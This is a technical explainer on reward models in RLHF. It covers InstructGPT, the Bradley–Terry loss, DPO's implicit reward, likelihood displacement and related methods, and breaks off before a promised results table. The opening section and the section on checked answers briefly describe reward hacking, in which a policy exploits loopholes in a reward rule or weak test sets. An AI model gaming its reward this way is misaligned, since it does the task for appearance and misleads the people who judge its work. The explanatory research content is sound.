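# Reward models in RLHF: explicit or implicit, pointwise or pairwise, token-level or response-level

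## What a reward model does and the three choices in its design

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a rule that gives the system a number, called a reward, for its actions, and the system changes its behaviour to earn more. For many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer or a faithful summary, nobody knows how to write that rule, and a system that trains hard on a poor one tends to exploit its loopholes, which researchers call reward hacking. RLHF instead learns the objective from human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. Researchers first applied RLHF to simulated robots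 and Atari games, and its best-known use now is in training large language models.

A reward model predicts how people would judge a language model's output. During training, a language model produces far more text than people could evaluate, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, train a reward model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. The language model learns from the judgements only through these predictions, so errors in the predictions affect what it learns.

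### From human judgements to a trained language model

Most later work follows or departs from the pattern set by OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe its three training stages in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3, a language model that could continue text but often ignored instructions, and hired about 40 contractors to write and judge responses. In the first stage, they trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers, using about 13,000 prompts. A frozen copy of the result is the *reference model*. The copy that keeps learning is the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Here, the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

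The second stage produced the reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses, so each ranking contained between six and 36 pairs. A *preference pair* is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers favour this kind of data partly because relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert answers (Rafailov, Sharma et al., *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). The OpenAI team then took a language model from the first stage, removed the final layer, which produces the next-word probabilities, and trained the network to output a single number for a prompt and a response. This reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because training a reward model of the larger size could be unstable.

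Pairs from the same ranking closely resemble each other, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They got better accuracy by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. This also saved computation because the network processed each response only once.

In the third stage, the policy answered about 31,000 further prompts without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) made high-scoring answers more likely. Contractors preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

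The human judgements used to train reward models are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. In a separate experiment, they split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. Those models picked the preferred response in 72.4 per cent of comparisons for contractors in the training groups and 69.6 per cent for the group left out. So the reward model predicted a contractor's choice about as well as a second contractor would have. A model that always predicted the majority's choice could do better, because a contractor agrees with the majority more often than with another contractor. If every pair were equally contested, agreement of 72.6 per cent would mean that such a model could reach about 84 per cent accuracy.

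### Turning comparisons into scores

A preference pair records only which response won, yet the reward model must output a number. The usual bridge is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical assumption from 1952. It holds that each response *y* to a prompt *x* has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

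Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) liken the score to an Elo rating in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Each chess player has one rating, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game.

Training adjusts the network so that its predictions fit the recorded choices. For each preference pair the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

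loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

with the natural logarithm. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1, the predicted probability that the chosen response wins is σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. Had the contractor picked the other response, the model would have given that outcome a probability of only 0.27, for a loss of 1.31. Widening the gap from 1 to 2 in the right direction would raise the probability to 0.88 and cut the loss to 0.13.

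Disagreement among contractors keeps the gap between the two responses' scores from widening indefinitely. If seven in ten prefer response A, the average loss is lowest when the model gives A a 0.7 probability of being preferred, which requires a gap of 0.85. The gap is therefore smaller when contractors are more evenly split, at least where the data contain enough judgements of similar pairs.

Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. Add 5 to both scores in the example and they become 6.2 and 5.2. The difference is still 1, the probability 0.73 and the loss 0.31. In general, for any amount c(x) that depends on the prompt alone,

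(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The data thus never fix the zero point of the scale, which may differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore weak evidence that the first response is better, because no training pair contains responses to different prompts. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting all the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero. Unlike shifting the scores, multiplying them changes the predicted probability. Doubling the two scores to 2.4 and 0.4 doubles the gap and raises the probability to 0.88.

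### Maximising reward without drifting too far

A policy that simply maximised the score would soon write text unlike anything the contractors had judged, where the reward model's predictions are least reliable. This is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The policy π maximises

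average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself generates, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a given prompt it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], over responses y drawn from π.

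The penalty is zero when the policy and the reference model have the same distribution, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are improbable under the reference model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty also preserves variety by stopping the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

To illustrate the trade-off between reward and penalty, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with scores 1.2 and 0.2, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. A policy that keeps these probabilities gets an average reward of 0.70 and incurs no penalty. The table compares it with two policies that give the higher-scoring response more probability.

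| Probability of the better response | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective with β = 1 | Objective with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 99% | 1.19 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 1.13 |

The moderate policy does best of the three under the strong penalty, and the extreme policy does best under the weak one. The per-prompt constant is harmless here too, because it raises every policy's average reward by the same amount and so doesn't change which policy is best. Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma, alongside the matching lemma for preferences.

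### Three choices

InstructGPT's reward model is a separate network that scores one response at a time and gives the whole response a single number. Each of these three properties has an alternative. Wang, Bi and colleagues at Salesforce used these distinctions to group reward models in *A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques* in July 2024. They have since rewritten the survey with a new title and structure, so readers need the original version to find this grouping.

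**Explicit or implicit.** An *explicit reward model* is a model trained to output a reward, like the one in InstructGPT. An *implicit reward model* uses the language model's own probabilities to define the reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. If training has made a response 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference model, the logarithm is 2, and with β = 0.1 the implicit reward is 0.2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, derives this expression from the objective above and trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate explicit reward model.

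**Pointwise or pairwise.** A *pointwise reward model* scores one response at a time. It might give one summary a score of 1.2 and another 0.2. A *pairwise preference model* takes two responses together and returns the probability that the first is better, which might be 0.73 for the same two summaries. It need not score either one individually.

**Response-level or token-level.** The answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra, founded in 1788" gives the right city but the wrong date. A *response-level reward* is a single number for the whole answer, perhaps a middling one. A *token-level reward* is a separate number for each token (a word or word fragment), so the date's tokens can score badly while "Canberra" scores well. Working out which parts of a response contributed to its reward is called *credit assignment*.

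The KL penalty can make a response-level reward model look token-level. InstructGPT applies the penalty at every token, but its reward model is still response-level because it scores the response only once, at the end.

Later surveys classify reward models in similar ways. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) keeps the division between pointwise and pairwise scoring but treats implicit rewards as one of three reward formats, alongside numerical scores and written critiques. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes networks with a scoring layer, models that write out their verdict, and implicit rewards. Both describe granularity as a choice between the outcome and the steps of a solution, whereas the Salesforce survey describes it as a choice between responses and tokens. Steps suit mathematical reasoning better than tokens because a single token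 of a proof is rarely right or wrong by itself.

### Where particular methods fall

Six other methods show how the choices combine. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, resembles DPO but uses a different loss. KTO, named after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, learns from responses individually labelled good or bad; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced it in *KTO* (2024). Nash learning, described in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), trains a network to compare two responses directly. Token-level DPO refers to variants that treat DPO's reward as a sum of rewards for single tokens. A *process reward model* scores the intermediate steps of a solution. A generative judge is a language model that writes an assessment, which may include a score or a choice between two responses.

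| Method | Explicit or implicit | Pointwise or pairwise | Unit of reward | Labels given by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Explicit | Pointwise | Response | Same |
| DPO | Implicit | Pointwise | Response | Same |
| IPO | Implicit | Pointwise in form | Response | Implicit, preference, response |
| KTO | Implicit | Pointwise | Response | Same |
| Nash learning | Explicit | Pairwise | Response | First label blank, the others the same |
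| Token-level DPO | Implicit | Pointwise | Token | Same |
| Process reward model | Usually explicit | Usually pointwise | Step | Not listed |
| Generative judge | Explicit | Either | Usually response | Not listed |

IPO's label is debatable, but under the definitions used here, which are based on a model's inputs and outputs, it has a pointwise implicit reward. Its loss computes the same log-ratio as DPO for each response separately and pushes the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target. IPO does not train a network that takes two responses and outputs a preference. Wang and colleagues class it with the preference models, with some reason, because its objective replaces the Bradley–Terry score with the probability that a response beats another drawn from a fixed distribution. Another survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*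 (2024), calls IPO "preference model free", but the phrase there means that the loss does not need the Bradley–Terry assumption, not that the reward is pointwise or pairwise.

The blank beside Nash learning is easier to fill, because the method trains its preference model as a separate network before training the policy. That makes the model explicit in the ordinary sense. The Salesforce paper defines an explicit reward model as one that assigns a reward to each prompt and response. A pairwise model does not fit that definition, which may be why the entry is blank.

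The table also classifies self-rewarding language models as implicit and pointwise. In that method, a language model grades its own responses in writing, and the grades are used to build preference pairs for DPO. The label is right for the DPO step, but the grading step uses a generative judge, which is an explicit reward model. A single training procedure can therefore contain two reward models, one implicit and one explicit.

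### The form of the data and the form of the model

A reward model is pointwise or pairwise depending on whether it needs one response or two as input after training. The most common confusion is to call a model pairwise because it learned from pairs, but nearly all pointwise models did too. The Bradley–Terry loss is computed from two responses, but the network processes them one at a time, so the trained model can score a single response.

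Wang and colleagues list the type of feedback in separate columns from the type of reward. InstructGPT, DPO and KTO all have a pointwise reward, but InstructGPT and DPO use preference feedback, while KTO uses binary feedback.

A pointwise reward can be learned from data that contains no pairs, as in KTO. KTO uses the same implicit reward as DPO, a scaled log-ratio, but each training example is a single response marked good or bad. The loss compares the response's reward with a reference point, based on how far the policy has drifted from the reference model overall, and pushes good responses above that point and bad ones below it. Ethayarajh and colleagues could therefore split *n* preference pairs into 2*n* separately marked responses, discarding the information about which responses had been paired. KTO trained this way matched or exceeded DPO on models of 1 billion to 30 billion parameters.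 This does not show that pairs are useless, since the two methods also differ in their loss, and the researchers conclude that no single loss is best in every setting.

### Learned rewards and checked answers

Some tasks need no learned reward model. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or run code against a set of tests, and use the result as the reward. Wu describes how DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, was trained with rule-based rewards of this kind for accuracy and format. By 2026, developers often train models on mathematics and code using automatically checked answers. Such a check usually works like a pointwise, response-level reward, giving one score to each finished answer. It avoids the cost of collecting preferences, and there is no reward network for the policy to exploit, although the policy may still exploit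 a weak set of tests. It also gives the full reward to a correct answer that rests on faulty reasoning.

Learned reward models are still used for judgments that have no answer key, such as whether a reply is helpful, harmless or clear, or whether a summary leaves out the main point. According to Zhong and colleagues, developers use them to select examples for fine-tuning, to supply the reward while the policy trains, and to rank candidate responses after training. The simplest form of ranking is *best-of-n*, which means sampling *n* responses and keeping the one that the reward model ranks first. Learned models have a role in ranking even in mathematics, because a user's question, unlike a training problem, usually comes without a solution that a program could check the candidates against. A reward model must therefore estimate which candidate is right.

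## Explicit and implicit rewards: a separate scorer or the policy's own probabilities

An explicit reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. A language model has two parts. A large neural network reads the text so far and turns it into a list of numbers, the *hidden representation*, and a final matrix converts that list into a probability for each possible next token. To build a reward model, developers keep the network and replace the matrix with a single list of weights, as long as the hidden representation. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the reward as

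r(x, y) = u · h(x, y),

where h(x, y) is the hidden representation at the end of the prompt and response, u is the list of weights, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If h had only three entries, say (2, −1, 0.5), and u were (0.4, 0.1, 1), the reward would be 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.2. The network reads from left to right, so only the last position has a representation that takes in the whole response.

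An implicit reward model keeps the language model's original output matrix, so it can still generate text. Explicit and implicit reward models can start from the same language model and train on the same preference pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss. They differ only in how they compute the reward.

### Training and using a separate scorer

Training an explicit reward model updates both the new weights and the whole network beneath them. InstructGPT's reward model is the standard historical example. Ouyang and colleagues describe a general recipe that starts from the imitation-trained model, but they started their final reward model from a GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on public question-answering and reasoning datasets. They kept this starting point mostly for historical reasons, and others gave similar results. Each training batch held the rankings for 64 prompts, or up to 64 × 36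 = 2,304 comparisons. Changing the learning rate by up to half made little difference, but a second pass through the data quickly caused overfitting.

A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on unseen comparisons, but its instability made it a poor starting point for InstructGPT's *value function*, which began as a copy of the reward model. PPO needs this network to predict how much reward a response will earn, so that the policy can learn from doing better or worse than expected.

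A trained scorer has several uses besides reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues used theirs to choose which version of the imitation-trained model to keep. A scorer can also pick the best of *n* responses, though this requires generating many responses per question. In a dialogue experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, the gains levelled off at about 128. A scorer can also label new preference pairs. For a test on film reviews, the same researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and ranked them with a sentiment classifier. This gave six pairs per opening, or 150,000 in total, without human judgements.

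### Deriving the implicit reward

DPO begins with the objective from RLHF, reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. For one prompt, the policy π should maximise the average, over its own responses, of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise, the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y)/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine into one:

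log { π(y | x) / [π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)] }.

The expression in square brackets is the reference model's probability, scaled up for responses with a high reward and down for those with a low one. These scaled values need not add up to one. Their total over all possible responses is the normalising constant Z(x), and dividing by it gives a proper probability distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

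The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The term log Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π*, so π* is the optimal policy.

We can check the formula on the earlier prompt, whose two responses have scores of 1.2 and 0.2 and equal reference probabilities. With β = 1, the formula gives the better response a probability of 73 per cent. The objective is then 0.82, slightly above the 0.81 for the policy that gives that response a probability of 80 per cent.

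Rafailov and colleagues took this formula from earlier work. What they added was to run it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Anyone who had the best policy could therefore recover the reward behind it, except for the last term. Computing Z(x) means adding up every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) appears in both and cancels:

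P(A beats B) = σ( β log [π*(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − β log [π*(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)] ).

The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training and fits it to the recorded preferences. Writing r̂(x, y) for the implicit reward β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], the DPO loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( r̂(x, chosen) − r̂(x, rejected) ).

This is the loss of an explicit reward model with a different formula for the reward. Each update pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, weighted by the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong ordering. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently therefore have little effect. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the language model could degenerate.

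Textbooks and surveys, including *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), often describe DPO as removing the need for explicit reward modelling. This is accurate in that DPO removes the separate reward network and its training stage. But DPO still defines an implicit reward, which anyone with the policy's and the reference model's probabilities can compute.

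The log-ratio form also doesn't restrict which preferences the model can express. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every response some probability, any reward function can be put in this form by a shift that depends only on the prompt, and that exactly one such shift works. This guarantee applies to ideal policies, but a real network trained on a limited number of pairs may end up far from π*. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the KL constraint built into DPO holds only at the optimum, not during training. PPO, by contrast, computes the KL penalty on every response it samples.

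### Why implicit rewards cannot be compared across prompts

The constant cancels only between answers to the same prompt. Suppose an easy question has two answers with true rewards of 5 and 4, and a hard one has two with rewards of 1 and 0. If the reference model splits its probability equally in both cases and β is 1, the best policy gives each question's better answer a probability of 73 per cent. The implicit rewards are then 0.38 and −0.62 for both questions, although both answers to the easy question have higher true rewards than either answer to the hard one.

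Explicit scores have the same weakness in principle, because preference pairs never fix the zero point. In an implicit model, however, a reward of zero means that the response is equally probable under the policy and the reference model, which has little to do with quality. Probabilities must add up to one, so a policy can't raise the reward of every response to a prompt, however good they all are. For responses sampled from the reference model, the average implicit reward is −β times a KL divergence, so it is never above zero.

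Implicit rewards can still be compared across responses to the same prompt. *GIFT* (Wang, 2025) uses this to train on implicit rewards without estimating Z(x). The method samples a group of responses to a prompt and subtracts the group's average implicit reward from each response's reward, which removes β log Z(x). It then divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes β.

### The same loss with a less likely answer

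The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' rewards, and very different policies can produce the same gap. The table shows two policies that training might reach when β = 0.1 and the responses have log-probabilities of −45 and −48 under the reference model.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −45 | −48 |
| Log-probability, first policy | −42 | −50 |
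| Implicit reward, first policy | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Log-probability, second policy | −47 | −55 |
| Implicit reward, second policy | −0.2 | −0.7 |

For the first policy, the log-probability of the chosen response rises by 3 and that of the rejected one falls by 2. Multiplying by 0.1 gives rewards of 0.3 and −0.2, a gap of 0.5. The predicted probability of the recorded preference is σ(0.5) = 0.62 and the loss is 0.47, down from 0.69 before training, when both rewards were zero. For the second policy, the log-probabilities fall by 2 and 7, which gives the same gap and loss. But the chosen response is now about 20 times as likely as before under the first policy and about a seventh as likely under the second.

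The second policy ranks this pair as well as the first, but it may generate worse responses, because both responses in the pair lost probability to other text that nobody judged. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls as the loss falls. They class it as benign when the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones.

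Both kinds appeared in their smallest experiment, in which they trained three language models on one prompt at a time with one-word answers. Training Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest. This was harmless because variants such as lowercase "yes" gained probability instead. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised that of "Yes".

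Earlier explanations blamed long responses, large numbers of conflicting examples or limited model capacity. A single prompt with one-word answers rules these out as necessary causes. Razin, Malladi and colleagues trace the problem to the geometry of the network. Each token has its own list of numbers in the final matrix, and preferring one token to another moves the hidden representation along the difference between their two lists. Suppose that "No" is (3, 0), "Never" is (4, 1) and "Yes" is (−3, 0). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, −1). A step in that direction changes the tokens' scores by −3 for "No", −5 for "Never" and +3 for "Yes". "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained most. (The sketch leaves out updates to the token lists themselves, which work in favour of "No".)

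For longer responses, the researchers derived a similarity score from the hidden representations of the chosen and rejected text. They then trained models on sets of 512 pairs, each set with a different degree of similarity. The chosen responses lost more probability in sets with more similar pairs, and gained probability in the least similar sets. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect. Displacement thus depends more on the training pairs than on DPO itself.

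Displacement can do serious damage when the pairs are bad in this sense. The same team tried to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model and marked a refusal as preferable to compliance. Both models already refused often, so in over 70 per cent of cases both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the preferred one. After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and that of Google's Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another had made both refusals less likely and compliance more likely. General instruction-following seems less vulnerable, since many acceptable answers can absorb the lost probability. Mathematics has few correct answers, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links displacement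 to several reports that DPO harms mathematical reasoning.

### Remedies for likelihood displacement

One remedy is to choose better pairs. When Razin, Malladi and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, DPO raised the refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but keeping more than that made the rates drop again. Filtering therefore discards at least 85 per cent of the data, which is a serious drawback where human judgements are scarce. They also tested keeping all the data and adding a term to the loss that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response. This also prevented the drop in refusals, though it raised them less than filtering did.

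Other researchers change how the loss treats the two responses. *ACPO* (2026) reports that, in tests on models that take both images and text, the chosen response's reward under DPO rises briefly and then falls. Its method mostly lowers the rejected response's reward and holds the chosen one's roughly steady. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes much of the displacement to a few tokens whose probability collapses, lowering that of the whole response, and adds a term to limit the collapse.

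The drift penalty does not rule out displacement, even though both responses end up far from the reference model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the DPO loss stays exactly the same if the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, typically two per prompt. Let t be a response's probability divided by its reference probability. Each response adds to the KL penalty in proportion to t log t, which is lowest at t = 0.37, not at t = 1. When the penalty covers all responses, lowering the probability of one means raising the probability of others, and the total penalty is lowest when the policy matches the reference model. When it covers only two, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty cuts both to 37 per cent of their reference probability or less, provided that some response outside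 the data has at least as high a reward. This proves that the DPO loss permits displacement, but not that training must lead to it.

Their remedy, SquaredPO, replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. The implicit reward changes from β log t to β (log t)/t, so it falls much faster as a response becomes less likely. Suppose β is 0.1 and training creates a reward gap of 0.5 by lowering only the rejected response's probability. That probability must fall to 0.7 per cent of its original value under DPO, but only to 27 per cent under SquaredPO.

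Pipano and colleagues compared the methods by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. With DPO, 99.6 per cent of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three passes, compared with 4.2 per cent with SquaredPO. GPT-4 then judged each trained model's summaries against the original model's.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
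|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided the damage from long training, but it barely improved on the original model, and after one pass DPO matched or slightly beat SquaredPO. The researchers used standard DPO settings without tuning them for their own method. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, though less than under DPO. The condition the researchers derive is necessary for preventing this displacement, but it has not been proven sufficient.

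### Borderline cases

SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, has no reference model. As Raheja and Pochhi set it out, its reward is the policy's average log-probability per token, multiplied by β:

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) · log π(y | x),

where |y| is the number of tokens. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with a fixed margin γ subtracted from the gap, so the chosen response must win by a clear distance. With β = 2, a 30-token response with a log-probability of −42 gets a reward of −2.8, and a 25-token response at −50 gets −4.0. The gap is 1.2, and a margin of 0.5 reduces it to 0.7, for a loss of 0.40.

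SimPO's reward can reasonably be called implicit because it is computed from the policy's own probabilities, although it doesn't meet the strict definition of a scaled log-ratio to a reference model. If a reference model gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability, the average log-ratio per token would equal SimPO's average log-probability plus a constant, which cancels when two responses are compared. SimPO lacks DPO's link to the RLHF objective because dividing by length breaks the derivation, and a SimPO policy is not generally the best policy for its own reward under a KL penalty. Before preference training, DPO's reward is zero for every response, whereas SimPO's reward already ranks responses by their average log-probability, a measure of how fluent they are under the model.

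KTO fits the strict definition, since it uses DPO's log-ratio unchanged. But its thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels come without a second response to the same prompt, so nothing cancels β log Z(x). The general reference point in KTO's loss can't replace this term, which varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose 90 per cent of the reference model's answers to an easy prompt are good, but only 1 per cent of its answers to a hard one. If training multiplies the probability of every good answer to a prompt by the same factor, that factor can be at most 1.1 for the easy prompt and 100 for the hard one. With β = 0.1, the highest rewards those answers can reach are 0.01 and 0.46, so the same thumbs-up corresponds to very different rewards. KTO's reward can still rank answers to one prompt, but it doesn't provide an absolute scale of good and bad, even though the labels look like one.

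UNA, which Wang describes as an extension of DPO, fits the log-ratio to numerical scores by minimising the squared difference between them. It drops the log Z(x) term, so an exact fit is possible only if the scores for each prompt make Z(x) equal to one.

Razin, Lin and colleagues note that every language model formally defines an implicit reward. The derivation of π* shows that any policy is the best one for the reward given by its own log-ratio. A model fine-tuned on contracts thus defines a reward for sounding like a contract. A policy trained with PPO also defines a reward, and if training reached the exact optimum, its log-ratio would reproduce the explicit reward up to a constant for each prompt. Whether an implicit reward matches anyone's preferences depends on the training data and can only be determined by testing on unseen pairs. A copy of the reference model gives every response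 a reward of zero, so its reward cannot rank responses.

The implicit reward also depends on both the policy and the reference model. Suppose a policy gives two responses log-probabilities of −42 and −50. If the reference model gives them −45 and −55, the log-ratios are 3 and 5, so the second response gets the higher reward. If a different reference model gives them −50 and −52, the log-ratios are 8 and 2, so the first does. Changing β rescales every reward without changing the ranking. Raheja and Pochhi add that the reward is unreliable for responses to which the reference model assigns very low probability, and undefined where that probability is zero.

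An implicit reward model can score responses well without being able to generate good ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Pythia-1B, on pairs of routes through a network of points. The chosen route in each pair was a valid tour, which follows existing links and visits every point once before returning to the start. Such a tour is hard to find but easy to check. The implicit reward model picked the valid tour in 99.3 per cent of unseen pairs, against 98.0 per cent for an explicit one, yet it could not generate a single valid tour. This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much training has changed a response's probability, not how high that probability is. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.5 for a valid tour over an invalid one means that training has multiplied the ratio of their probabilities by e^5, or about 148. A valid tour that started at one in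 a trillion would still be very unlikely after a gain of that size.

### What each approach costs

PPO uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a later reinforcement learning method, drops the value function. As Wang explains, GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model.

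| Method | Networks in use | Networks in training | New responses during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | Policy, reference, reward, value | Policy, value | Yes |
| GRPO, learned reward | Policy, reference, reward | Policy | Yes |
| DPO or KTO | Policy, reference | Policy | No |
| SimPO | Policy | Policy | No |

How much memory DPO saves depends on the size of the scorer relative to the policy. Training the largest InstructGPT involved two networks of 175 billion parameters and two of 6 billion. That is 362 billion in total, only 3 per cent more than the 350 billion DPO would need. For the smallest InstructGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters, the total was 14.6 billion, while DPO would need 2.6 billion. Because DPO's dataset is fixed, a developer can also compute the reference model's log-probabilities once and store them, instead of keeping that model in memory.

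DPO's larger saving comes from not sampling responses during training. InstructGPT's policy generated about 256,000 responses during reinforcement learning, each up to 1,000 tokens long, and a language model must run once for every token it generates. DPO trains on existing responses, and a model can process all the tokens of an existing response in one run. Someone still has to produce and judge the responses in the dataset, so the saving is greatest when suitable pairs are already available.

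In the first tests, DPO did at least as well as PPO with less computation. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of up to 6 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO's, and human raters chose DPO's summaries over PPO's in 58 per cent of direct comparisons. These are small models on a narrow task, and Raheja and Pochhi cite later work in which PPO does better when the preference data lack variety. DPO can learn only from the responses in its dataset, whereas PPO can generate a good response that the dataset lacks, and the reward model may score it highly.

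A separate scorer is also easier to reuse. Ouyang and colleagues trained one reward model and used it for policies of three sizes. A policy trained with DPO can score another model's responses, but only together with its reference model, whereas an explicit scorer is a single network. Training a second policy with DPO requires repeating the whole procedure on the preference pairs.

Both kinds of reward go out of date as the policy changes. An explicit model stays fixed while the policy moves towards text unlike the model's training data, so developers usually collect new comparisons and retrain it. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, although most of their comparisons came from imitation-trained models. DPO's implicit reward changes with every update because it is computed from the policy, but it gains no new information about what people prefer. In iterative DPO, developers therefore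 repeatedly sample responses from the current policy, have them judged, and train on the new pairs. This brings back much of the sampling that DPO had avoided, and also the separate scorer if the judge is an explicit reward model.

Wang's GIFT combines explicit and implicit rewards in a single loss. It samples a group of responses from the current policy, scores them with an explicit reward, and trains the policy so that its standardised implicit rewards match the standardised explicit ones. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges answers to general instructions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way won 49 per cent of comparisons after a correction for length, against 35 per cent for GRPO. Its answers were almost twice as long, so the result depends heavily on how well that correction works.

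## How well explicit and implicit rewards generalise

In tests, explicit reward models usually judge new responses better than implicit ones, although the two can share a starting network, training data and loss. Researchers mostly measure this by *ranking accuracy*, the share of unseen preference pairs in which a reward model gives the chosen response the higher score. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

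### Familiar data and shifted data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B both as explicit reward models and, with DPO, as implicit ones. They did this separately with preference pairs from Arena and HH-RLHF, where people judged the responses, and from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 did. They then tested every reward model on unseen pairs from its own training set and on five other datasets, covering chat, question answering and summarisation. The table averages the results over the three starting models.

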